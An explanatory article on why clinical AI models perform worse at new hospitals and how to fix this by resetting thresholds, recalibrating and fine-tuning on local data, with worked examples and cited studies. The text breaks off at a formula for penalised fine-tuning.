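# Fine-tuning clinical AI models on local hospital data: how much performance improves and how much data it takes

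## Why a clinical model can perform worse at a new hospital

A clinical AI model is a computer program that uses data about a patient, such as a chest radiograph or a set of blood results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some later harm. Developers build these models from the past cases of one hospital or a handful, and the models often perform worse at other hospitals. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) traces the problem back to 1961, when Homer Warner's pioneering probabilistic model of symptoms and disease failed on data from elsewhere.

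One remedy is fine-tuning, in which the new hospital continues training the model on its own labelled cases. Labelling takes time and fine-tuning can go wrong, so the hospital first needs to know what kind of performance loss it faces. The source model is the model as it arrives, the local site is the hospital that wants to use it, and as-is use means running the model there unchanged.

### From a patient to a score

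A computer stores a radiograph as a grid of brightness values. A neural network multiplies these values by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats this through many layers until it produces one score between 0 and 1. A model for patient records does the same with ages, heart rates, test results and diagnosis codes. The simplest kind, logistic regression, has a single layer. It computes z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the x's are the patient's values and the w's are the weights, and turns z into a score with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

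Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to bring its scores for past cases closer to the labels. The labels come from a reference standard, which may be a biopsy, an expert's reading or just the routine report. This procedure doesn't distinguish signs of disease from other patterns that happened to accompany disease at the source hospital, so the weights will reflect any pattern that reduced the error there.

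### What the performance figures measure

In an invented example, a model scores ten patients at the source hospital. The four with the disease get 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the six healthy patients get 0.50, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUC), measures how well a model ranks diseased patients above healthy ones. Pairing each diseased patient with each healthy one gives 24 pairs. The diseased patient has the higher score in 22 of them, and the other two pairs both involve the diseased patient at 0.30. The AUROC is therefore 22/24, or 0.92. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

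To turn a ranking into a decision about whom to call back, the hospital picks an operating threshold, say 0.40, and flags everyone who scores above it. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients above the threshold, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients below it, here five of six, or 83%. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 would catch the fourth diseased patient but add a second false alarm.

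Calibration means that a model's scores, read as probabilities, match how often patients have the disease. Among many patients who score 0.30, for example, about 30% should have it. Ten patients are too few to check this at each score, but their scores add up to 4.0 and four of them are ill, so the model is right on average. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed frequency when patients are grouped into bins by score, with zero being perfect.

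Now move the model to a local site and keep the threshold at 0.40.

| What changes at the local site | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill patients: sum of scores / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (source hospital) | 0.92 | 75% | 83% | 4.0 / 4 |
| A different scanner halves every score | 0.92 | 25% | 100% | 2.0 / 4 |
| Ten times as many healthy patients, same scores | 0.92 | 75% | 83% | 17.5 / 4 |
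| One ill patient drops from 0.70 to 0.20, one healthy patient rises from 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% | 67% | 4.0 / 4 |

When the scanner halves the scores, the ranking of patients stays the same, and lowering the threshold to 0.20 restores the original sensitivity and specificity exactly. When the disease is rarer, sensitivity and specificity don't change, but the probabilities are far too high, and only 3 of 13 flagged patients are ill, compared with 3 of 4 before. Recalibration can correct the probabilities by adjusting the scores with a few fitted numbers, without changing the model's weights. Neither a new threshold nor ordinary recalibration changes the order of patients, so neither helps in the last row, where the ranking is damaged. Fixing the ranking requires changing something deeper, such as the weights, and this need is the main reason to fine-tune.

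### What differs between hospitals

Dataset shift is any difference between the source data and the local data. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives the usual taxonomy of these shifts for imaging, and the different types harm a model's performance in different ways.

A change in **disease frequency** worsens calibration. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the disease, and specificity only from those without it, so changing the ratio of the two groups doesn't affect either measure. It doesn't affect AUROC either. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves this for the case where only the frequency changes. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested it on 30 medical image tasks by removing test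 images until the most common class was up to ten times the size of the rarest. Calibration error grew with the imbalance, and thresholds tuned on balanced data were no longer the best choice, but AUROC did not get worse. In practice, more than the frequency can differ between hospitals. A hospital with more disease may also have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, and reviews of diagnostic models have found that sensitivity and specificity vary with disease frequency.

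**Patients** differ between hospitals in age, other illnesses and severity, and the effect depends on whether the model diagnoses a current condition or predicts a future one. A model of ten-year heart risk can rank people more easily in a general practice, where some are 30 and some are 80, than in a clinic where everyone is 65 and diabetic, but its probabilities can still be right for each person in both places. Van Amsterdam therefore expects prognostic models to keep their calibration but gain or lose AUROC, which measures ranking, and diagnostic models to keep their AUROC while their calibration changes. In 1,170 external tests of 342 cardiovascular models, AUROC changes varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This is consistent with the expectation about AUROC, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the data had no usable information on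 calibration. If the disease itself looks different in the new patients, even a diagnostic model ranks them less well, and Castro and colleagues see no general correction for that.

A change of **scanner** or image-processing software often damages only a model's threshold and calibration. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) tested a mammography model on a make of scanner absent from its training. AUROC held up, but sensitivity plus specificity minus one (1 for a perfect test, 0 for a useless one) was only 0.30 with the old threshold. Realigning the scores raised it to 0.65. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in live use. Google's mammography model ran silently at two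 London screening services in 2023 with a threshold set on images from 2016. AUROC was 0.98 in both periods, but until the team reset the threshold, the model marked 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall at the two services, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

A change of scanner can also make a model worse at ranking images by cancer risk, though the evidence for this is thinner. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial product on Swiss screening images from three makes of machine. With the same threshold for all three, it detected 90.5% of cancers on Siemens images, 90.5% on GE images and 65.7% on Philips images. A threshold chosen for the Philips machine raised its detection rate to only 77.1%, which suggests that the model also ranked Philips images less accurately. But the Philips group included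 only 35 cancers, so the true detection rate with that threshold could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

**Recording practice** is the main concern for models that read patient records. Lasko and colleagues point out that two hospitals can file equivalent blood tests under different codes, or report them in different units, so that the model receives a wrong value or none. The presence of a result is also informative, because doctors order tests when they suspect something, but ordering habits vary between hospitals. These problems affect only some patients, so they tend to make the model's ranking of patients less accurate.

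Differences in **labelling practice** can change a model's measured performance because they change the standard used to judge it. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, compared chest radiograph models across several datasets and attributed poor generalisation to differences in labels, not in images. A sepsis model from Epic, a vendor of hospital record software, performed worse in an outside evaluation, at least partly, according to Lasko and colleagues, because the evaluators defined sepsis more carefully. In such a comparison, all the performance measures can fall even if the model is no less useful at the bedside. Fine-tuning on the local labels would then teach the model the local labelling habits, good or bad.

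### Pneumonia at three hospital systems, 2018

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) made radiologists take the problem seriously. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH radiographs, one on Mount Sinai radiographs and one on both, and tested each on patients who were not in its training data. They used the Indiana radiographs only for testing.

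The model trained on NIH films had an AUROC of 0.750 on NIH test films and 0.695 on Mount Sinai films. The model trained on Mount Sinai films had an AUROC of 0.802 on Mount Sinai test films and 0.717 on NIH films. Neither model did detectably worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so only a large drop could have been detected. A model trained on films from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their pooled test films and 0.815 in Indiana.

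That 0.931 greatly overstated how well the model could detect pneumonia. Tested on each hospital's films separately, the same model scored 0.805 and 0.733. Pneumonia labels were on 34.2% of Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of NIH films, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, scored 0.861 on the pooled set. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital from the image was right for over 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films, helped by features such as the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated emergency from ward films without error; the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

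To test whether networks would exploit this, the team drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% had pneumonia overall. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, AUROC was 0.739 on pooled test films and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia was at Mount Sinai, AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled films but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The gain on the pooled films came from recognising the hospital, which does not help predict pneumonia elsewhere.

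The drop in a model's performance at a new hospital is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning can recover, because some hospitals' films or labels are harder. In this study, the Mount Sinai model fell by 0.085 at the NIH, but a model trained at the NIH scored only 0.750 there, so local training improved on the imported model by about 0.03. The NIH model fell by less, 0.055, when moved to Mount Sinai, but it trailed the model trained there by 0.107. Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, found that the benefit of local training also varied across four large chest radiograph datasets. The model trained on each dataset always had the best average AUROC on it, but its lead over the imported models ranged from 0.007 to 0.128.

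### Mammography in four countries, 2026

Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun report a much larger loss in a June 2026 benchmark, *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*. They trained five network designs on one American collection of digitised film mammograms, three times each with different random seeds. Rad-DINO averaged an AUROC of only 0.703 on American images, and they left it out of the transfer test. They ran the other four unchanged on 1,032 Chinese, 509 Indian and 322 British images.

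Every model's AUROC fell by between 0.165 and 0.320. ResNet-50, a standard network that did best on the home images, fell from 0.867 to 0.568 on the Chinese images, 0.547 on the Indian and 0.630 on the British. With the threshold set for 95% specificity, its sensitivity dropped from 47% to between 11% and 14%, and its calibration error rose from 0.055 to between 0.19 and 0.25. Mammo-CLIP, a network already trained on mammograms paired with their reports, did slightly worse than ResNet-50 on the home images and held up better on the foreign ones, but its AUROC of 0.644 on the Indian images is still far too low to be usable.

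The cause of the drop is harder to identify than its size because scanner type, patients, labels and cancer frequency all differed at once. Cancer appeared in 40% of the American images, 70% of the Chinese and 16% of the British. The labels came from biopsies in China but from radiology reports in India and Britain. Cancer frequency alone cannot lower AUROC, for the reason given above, so some mixture of the other differences caused the drop. The home score is also slightly inflated, because the team chose the best version of each network using the same images from which it calculated the score.

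These were research models trained on data from a single, fairly old source, and their losses are not typical. Gabbualoy and colleagues cite a review of 89 radiology studies in which the median fall in AUROC at outside hospitals was about 0.03. A model will usually perform worse at a new hospital, but not drastically worse.

### Two meanings of fine-tuning

Gabbualoy and colleagues "fine-tuned" general pretrained networks, such as a ResNet-50 that had learned to sort everyday photographs, by training them to find cancer on American mammograms. They used no Chinese, Indian or British images in training. Zech and colleagues also started from general pretrained networks to build their pneumonia models. Fine-tuning in this sense produces the source model. A hospital that fine-tunes a finished mammography model on its own mammograms is adapting a source model, even if it uses the same software.

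Fine-tuning a source model differs from fine-tuning a general pretrained network because the source model already works to some degree. Training it on a few hundred local cases may raise its AUROC, lower it or leave it unchanged, so the fair comparison is with the source model used as is. A network trained on everyday photographs cannot diagnose anything, so the first labelled cases will almost certainly improve it. Studies of general pretrained networks therefore don't need to include that comparison. They usually compare one pretrained network with another, or with a network trained from scratch, meaning from random starting weights on the local data only.

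*Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) introduced a pretraining method, REMEDIS, and reported that models built with it needed far fewer labelled cases from new sites than models built on two older kinds of pretraining. This helps a developer choose how to build a model, but a hospital that already has a model learns little from it about whether 500 labelled cases of its own would improve that model. People nevertheless quote such results as if they answered that question.

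## Measuring the gap and trying cheaper corrections first

Before a hospital changes a source model's weights, it should find out what has gone wrong. Some faults can be fixed with few or no local labels, and the hospital can undo these fixes at once because they don't change the model. The hospital should first run the unmodified model on local cases and check that the input data are in the right form. It should then work out whether the ranking, the calibration or the threshold has failed, and try the simplest correction that fits.

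### Running the model as is

The test sample should resemble the patients the model will meet in use, so consecutive cases from the same clinics and scanners are best. The hospital labels them with the best reference standard it can afford, runs the model at the supplied threshold, and calculates AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and calibration. It should also record the alert rate, the share of all patients the model flags, which requires no labels and shows how much work the model will create.

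The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many patients in the sample have the disease, not on the sample's total size. If a model finds 40 of 50 diseased patients, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. Estimates for rare conditions are much less precise. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) had a radiologist read 200 randomly chosen outpatient films, and only about five showed a pneumothorax (air around the lung). The model's sensitivity was again 80%, but the confidence interval ran from 45% to 100%.

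A hospital that expects to correct the model should split its labelled cases at the start into one set for fitting corrections and another for testing them.

### Checking what reaches the model

If the result is bad, the first thing to check is the data pipeline. A blood glucose value in mmol/L is 18 times smaller than the same value in mg/dL, so a model built for mg/dL but given mmol/L will classify every patient as having dangerously low blood sugar. Lasko and colleagues warn that such a mismatch can be mistaken for a real difference between patients. With images, the equivalent errors are inverted brightness, a different crop or a missing resizing step.

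Two checks catch most of this, and neither needs labels. The hospital can ask the developer for a few example cases with their scores, run them through the local pipeline and see whether the scores match. It can also compare the average and range of each input with those in the source data.

Sometimes the pipeline works as designed but the local images still look different from the training images. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five standard networks to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye, each on one of three public collections in turn. AUROC averaged 0.913 on the collection used for training and 0.702 on the other two. Matching every photograph's colours to the average of the training photographs raised AUROC on the other two to 0.755, without labels from the new site. But they trained the networks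 again with colour matching, so a hospital would have to ask the developer to do the same and can't assume that colour matching would help a finished model.

### Telling the failures apart

Once the inputs are right, the local test results point to a remedy.

| Local result | What has failed | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC holds up, but sensitivity or specificity is wrong at the supplied threshold | Threshold | Reset the threshold |
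| AUROC holds up, but predicted probabilities don't match observed frequencies | Calibration | Recalibrate |
| AUROC has clearly fallen | Ranking | Look for better preprocessing, then consider fine-tuning |
| AUROC is near 0.5, even for a model trained locally | Possibly the labels or images | Check the reference standard |

A model can still rank films well at a new hospital even when its threshold for flagging a finding misses almost every case. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH chest radiographs and tested them on films from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The first network's AUROC averaged 0.824 over eight findings at Stanford, compared with 0.857 at the NIH. Its sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one in 121 films with oedema,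 but its AUROC for oedema was still above 0.82, so checking AUROC alone would have missed the problem.

Some results shifted the other way. The second network's sensitivity for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) rose from 49.5% to 70.0% at Stanford, so a model that reports several findings needs a separate check for each. In Hanoi, the first network's average AUROC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels may explain this increase, since five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

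### Resetting the threshold

A hospital with labelled local cases can easily reset the threshold. If it wants 90% sensitivity and has 50 diseased patients, it sorts their scores from high to low and sets the threshold just below the 45th. It then checks whether the specificity and alert rate at that threshold are acceptable. Another common method is to choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate equal weight, whatever the disease and however rare it is.

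Labelling enough routine films to find 50 cases of a rare condition is expensive. Rudolph and colleagues, at the university hospital in Munich, used mostly unlabelled films instead. They first calculated a pre-commercial chest radiograph model's sensitivity at every threshold, using 563 emergency-department films that were chosen to include plenty of disease and labelled by six radiology readers. They then ran the model on a year's routine upright films, 15,786 in all, and calculated the share it would flag at each threshold. They combined the two results into a curve of sensitivity against alert rate, with separate curves for inpatients and outpatients.

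They lowered each threshold until gaining one more percentage point of sensitivity would have meant flagging more than another 1% of all films. Past that point, the newly flagged films contain disease less often than films picked at random. They checked the resulting thresholds on 400 routine films that another radiologist had read.

| Finding and patients | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alert rate |
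|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung, outpatients | 0.145 → 0.009 | 46.8% → 87.2% | 98.0% → 69.3% | 10.6% → 44.0% |
| Fluid around the lung, inpatients | 0.145 → 0.033 | 76.3% → 93.5% | 88.8% → 66.4% | 40.6% → 59.1% |
| Possible pneumonia, outpatients | 0.185 → 0.044 | 53.2% → 97.9% | 86.9% → 29.4% | 18.2% → 69.9% |
| Nodules, inpatients | 0.089 → 0.186 | 90.9% → 90.9% | 68.3% → 82.0% | 38.7% → 22.0% |
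| Nodules, outpatients | 0.089 → 0.022 | 81.3% → 93.8% | 77.7% → 32.6% | 26.9% → 65.4% |

Inpatient nodules are the clearest success, with far fewer alerts and no loss of sensitivity, though the sensitivity estimate is based on only about eleven patients. The outpatient nodule threshold looks unusable because it flags two-thirds of films when only about 8% show nodules. Rudolph and colleagues describe their rule as the upper limit of what a hospital could justify, and a hospital could choose an earlier point on the curve. The method also assumes that the model detects disease as well in ward patients as in the emergency patients used to measure its sensitivity. Where the model is a licensed medical product, European rules may limit what a hospital can adjust.

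*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a tuberculosis screening project in Manila that set the first threshold for its chest radiograph software at 25. The team chose 25 because it would refer 35% of people for a sputum test, the same share as the radiologists on site had been referring. After two weeks the referral rate was 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28, then to 32 eight months later. Referrals dropped below 25%, and the share of screened people with confirmed tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The higher threshold may have missed cases, but nobody can tell, because people who scored below it were not sent for the test. A clinic can therefore use the referral rate to manage its workload, but not to estimate the software's sensitivity.

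### Recalibrating the probabilities

Some uses need the probability itself to be accurate, such as when doctors compare it with a risk level in a guideline. Recalibration usually adjusts the log-odds of the predicted probability. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p), and correspond to z in the logistic regression formula. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero.

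Platt scaling, also called logistic recalibration, fits two numbers to labelled local cases:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept a raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk. The slope b spreads the predictions out or pulls them together, and a fitted slope below 1 means the model's original predictions were too extreme. Temperature scaling fits only one number, T, and divides the log-odds by it, so it is Platt scaling with a = 0 and b = 1/T.

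Neither method changes AUROC as long as b is positive, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. For any two patients with old log-odds z₁ > z₂, the new log-odds differ by b(z₁ − z₂), which is still positive, so the first patient still ranks higher. If the fitted b is negative, the model is ranking local patients backwards, and the hospital should recheck its inputs and labels.

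In the invented example where the disease became rarer, the model's scores for 64 patients added up to 17.5, but only four of them were ill. With b fixed at 1, the best-fitting intercept is −1.98. The table compares how this intercept and a temperature of 2 change some of the scores.

| Old score | Old log-odds | New score, a = −1.98, b = 1 | New score, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
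| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

The order is the same in every column. With the new intercept, the 64 scores add up to 4.0, as they should. Temperature scaling cannot produce this total at any value of T, because it leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged. Ten healthy patients have that score, and they alone contribute five expected cases.

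The hospital also has to change the threshold after recalibrating. If it kept the old threshold of 0.40, the model would flag one ill patient instead of three. The equivalent threshold on the new scale is 0.084, which flags the same 13 patients as before. In general, a hospital can get any sensitivity and specificity that Platt scaling offers by moving the threshold on the old scores instead.

When only the disease frequency differs, the hospital can calculate the intercept without labelling individual cases. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which presents a model of antibiotic resistance, offers this option to outside hospitals. The method subtracts the log-odds of the training frequency from the log-odds of the local frequency and adds the difference to the log-odds of each prediction. In the example, the frequency drops from 40% to 6.25%, so the shift is −2.30 and the expected cases total 3.0. That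 is much better than 17.5, though labelled cases give a closer fit.

Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it needs few labels. In *MedJev* (2026), a test of a model that predicts hospital outcomes without training on each task, Platt scaling with 50 labelled patients cut the calibration error for deaths in hospital from 0.286 to about 0.03. Conventional models trained on up to 1,000 local labels never reached MedJev's AUROC for that outcome. A low calibration error isn't enough by itself, because a model that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated on average but has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

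The labels used for recalibration need to be local. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested temperature scaling on chest radiograph models moved from one American dataset to another, with the temperature fitted on the source data. Overall calibration error fell slightly, but the models' confidence in their wrong predictions got worse in every configuration.

### A pneumonia model from Guangzhou

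All three kinds of failure occurred together in a September 2026 study of children's chest radiographs. In *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries*, Nazim-E-Alam (2026) developed a pneumonia model on 5,824 films from Guangzhou, China. The model combined three networks, each using the whole film and a second view focused on the lungs. Without changing the model or its threshold, Nazim-E-Alam then ran it on 3,257 films from Bangladesh and 1,077 from Vietnam.

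| Test films | AUROC | Sensitivity at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | 0.976 | 95.1% |
| Bangladesh | 0.798 | 6.2% |
| Vietnam | 0.742 | 0% |

The model ranked patients considerably less well, but its sensitivity fell far more than that loss would suggest, partly because of the threshold. The threshold was 0.9999728, according to PYCAD's *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, a summary of the paper by a medical imaging software company. Nazim-E-Alam had chosen the threshold with the highest specificity that still gave at least 90% sensitivity on Guangzhou tuning films. Sick children in Guangzhou scored so close to 1 that this rule produced an extremely strict cut-off. In Bangladesh, specificity was 99.9% because the model flagged hardly anyone. A looser threshold, also set on Guangzhou films, gave 69.0% sensitivity in Bangladesh but only 15.9%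 in Vietnam, so the strict cut-off was only part of the problem.

Nazim-E-Alam next set aside 651 Bangladeshi films for adaptation and kept 2,606 for testing. Platt scaling with 163 labels raised sensitivity on the test films to 88.3%, but specificity fell to 47.9% and the model now flagged 78.5% of all films. AUROC did not change, because Platt scaling doesn't alter how the model ranks films. The model was no better at telling sick children from healthy ones, and the extra sensitivity came entirely from flagging more of them. When Nazim-E-Alam repeated the fit 200 times with different sets of 163 films, sensitivity recovered consistently but specificity varied a lot, so a hospital that did this once could not predict the specificity it would get.

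PYCAD reports 14.1 false alerts per 100 examinations, a rate that is low only because most of the children were ill. The published figures imply that about 73% of the test films showed pneumonia. In a clinic where 10% of children had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 56 alerts per 100 children, 47 of them false.

Fine-tuning seemed worth trying here because the ranking had failed and recalibration could not repair it. Nazim-E-Alam used 326 labels to retrain only the network's last block of layers. According to PYCAD, the result did not beat Platt scaling on AUROC. Platt scaling leaves AUROC unchanged, so fine-tuning did not improve on the source model's ranking. This is one result for one form of fine-tuning, and retraining more of the network or using more films might have done better. A damaged ranking is still a reason to try fine-tuning, but this result shows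 that it may not work.

### When fine-tuning is worth considering

The first condition is that, after the hospital has checked the inputs, AUROC is still too low for the intended use by more than sampling error could explain. The glaucoma study shows how little the simpler corrections achieve in that situation. Rahman and colleagues reset the threshold using 10% of each new collection, or 48 to 70 labelled photographs. Specificity rose from 50.6% to 67.0%, but sensitivity fell from 72.6% to 60.9%, so the average of the two improved by only about two points. Tripling the number of labels added less than one more point.

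Local training is also worthwhile only if the hospital's data can support better performance. In one of the three glaucoma collections, the imported networks had AUROCs of 0.660 and 0.758, depending on their source, while networks trained on about 340 of the collection's own photographs averaged 0.932. The test set had only 73 photographs, but a difference that large suggests that local training could help a great deal. In a fourth collection, the imported networks performed at chance, and networks trained on its own photographs reached only 0.523. Even the ratio of cup to disc in the optic nerve, a standard sign of glaucoma, barely separated the patients labelled as ill from the rest. A hospital with labels like those should question its reference standard before paying for more labels. Similarly, in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), neither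 fine-tuning nor a constant correction improved agreement with the hospital record, probably in part because the record was imprecise.

A hospital without a locally trained model can instead compare the existing model with its own radiologists on the same films. If the radiologists agree with the reference standard far more often than the model does, the images contain information that the model isn't using. If they do no better, the local cases may be hard.

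To fine-tune a model and use it on patients, the hospital also needs access to the weights, which a vendor may not give, and permission to use a modified model. It needs enough labelled cases for separate training and test sets. Before comparing the models on the test set, the hospital should reset the source model's threshold and recalibrate its probabilities on the same local cases used for fine-tuning. Otherwise it will credit fine-tuning with improvements that a new threshold would have produced.

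## How to fine-tune a model on local cases

Fine-tuning can mean fitting eight parameters or twenty million. A hospital's main choice is how many weights to change, and the right number depends largely on how many labelled cases it has. Whatever number it chooses, it first has to prepare the model, the labels and the data split.

### Preparing the model and the labels

The hospital needs the source model's weights, the code that prepares the model's inputs and the exact definition of each output. A vendor that supports fine-tuning may still limit access to it. In November 2025, Microsoft offered fine-tuning of CXRReportGen, which drafts chest radiograph reports, only through a private preview programme, according to its blog post *Fine-Tuning Healthcare AI Models* (jamesonmerkow, 2025). The post also advises hospitals to train on the inputs they will have in daily use. For example, if referral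 notes are often missing, some training cases should lack them too.

The team should fix any fault in image preparation before training, or it will use scarce labels on a problem that a line of code could correct. If a real difference in appearance remains, the hospital can reduce it before training. *Adaptation of a deep learning malignancy model from full-field digital mammography* (2020) matched the brightness distribution of a new type of breast image to that of the old type, then fine-tuned the model.

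Routine reports provide labels with little extra work but carry local labelling habits, so a hospital that can get only a few expert readings or biopsy results should reserve those for the test cases. An expert can sometimes label many scans without reading each one. In *Impact of Pretraining Length, Model Size, and Annotation Budget*, Cortina Uribe, Poulsen and colleagues (2026) labelled 51,135 radiotherapy scans by whether they showed a feeding tube. For each patient, an expert searched the scans in date order for the first one with a tube, and the team labelled all earlier scans "absent" and all later ones "present". This was quick, but it mislabels scans taken after a tube came out.

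### Splitting the cases

The hospital divides its labelled cases into a training set, used to adjust the weights, a validation set, used to guide choices such as when to stop training, and a test set. All images of one patient must go into the same set. Cortina Uribe and colleagues' scans came from only 1,562 patients, about 33 scans each, so a random split by scan would have put nearly every patient in all three sets. A model could then score well by recognising patients from the training set. For the same reason, the number of patients is a better measure of a dataset's size than the number of images.

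Duplicates can also end up in both the training and test sets under different names. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, searched a public collection of 647 breast ultrasound images for near-copies and removed 114. They also found that a widely used set of colonoscopy test images repeated images from another test set.

The test set stays unused until the final evaluation. If the team uses it to choose the learning rate, the stopping point, the threshold or the fine-tuning method, the final score will be too high.

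### What training does to the weights

Write θ for the model's weights, θ₀ for their values in the source model, and f(x; θ) for the model's output on case x. Fine-tuning starts at θ₀ and tries to reduce the average loss on the n local training cases:

L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label yᵢ. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs 2.30. At each step, the training program works out on a small batch of cases which direction of change would reduce the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little that way:

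new θ = old θ − η × gradient of L

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. If no gradient is longer than G, then after T steps the weights are at most η × T × G away from the source model, so a low learning rate and a small number of steps both keep the weights close to their source values. Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly η at most in one step. With 500 images in batches of 64, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes eight steps. Twenty epochs, or 160 steps, can move a weight by about 0.016 at a learning rate of 0.0001. At a learning rate of 0.01, they could move it by 1.6, enough to erase most of what the source model had learned. Freezing a layer keeps its weights at their source values.

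Staying close to the source weights matters because it limits overfitting. A network with millions of weights can memorise 500 labels and bring the training loss L(θ) almost to zero while getting worse on new patients. The source weights were learned from far more cases than the hospital has, and a model that stays near them keeps most of that information.

The team uses the validation set to decide when to stop training. After each epoch it calculates the loss on the validation cases, and at the end it keeps the version with the lowest loss. Rajaraman, Zamzmi and colleagues, in *Uncovering the effects of model initialization on deep model generalization*, trained chest radiograph models this way and also used the validation cases to choose the operating threshold. The team should include the recalibrated source model among the candidates, so that it can keep the original weights if no fine-tuned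 version does better. It can choose the learning rate the same way, trying perhaps 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001.

Stopping training too early can also mislead. Kutlusan and Li scored models on how closely their outlines of breast lesions on ultrasound overlapped with an expert's, with 1 meaning perfect overlap. At one outside hospital, a version with few trainable weights scored 0.030 lower than a larger one after 20 epochs, but 20 more epochs of training shrank the gap to 0.001.

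### Rare findings

If a finding appears on 2% of films, a random sample of 500 contains about ten examples. The model can reach a low average loss even if it performs poorly on those ten. The best remedy is to add more positive cases, which a hospital can often find by searching old reports. The hospital can also show the existing positives to the model more often, or give them more weight in the loss, as *Diagnostic accuracy of automated ACR BI-RADS breast density classification* did for uncommon density categories. Neither method adds information, and a model can easily memorise ten films if each is shown 49 times to match the 490 negatives.

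Both methods also distort the predicted probabilities. If a training set has ten positives and 490 negatives, weighting each positive 49 times as heavily as each negative makes the model behave as if half of all patients had the finding, so a patient with a true risk of 2% gets a score near 50%. Subtracting ln 49, or 3.89, from the log-odds approximately corrects this, but recalibrating on a set of cases in which the finding occurs at its natural frequency is safer. The validation and test sets need positive cases too. If there are too few for all three sets, the hospital can leave that finding's output as it was and fine-tune only the others, provided it trains only layers that the rare finding's output doesn't depend on.

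### Forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on new data can make it perform worse on the data it originally learned from, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because training adjusts the model's weights to improve performance on the local cases, with no penalty for getting worse on other patients.

In *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained a model to sort mammograms by breast density using images from a trial at 33 institutions, then fine-tuned it on images from Massachusetts General Hospital. The model improved on the hospital's images but got significantly worse on the trial images. Training on both datasets together gave a kappa, a measure of agreement with radiologists, of 0.67 on each, but a hospital rarely has a model's original training data.

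The team then added a penalty for moving away from the source weights:

L(θ) + λ × Σ Fⱼ × (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)²

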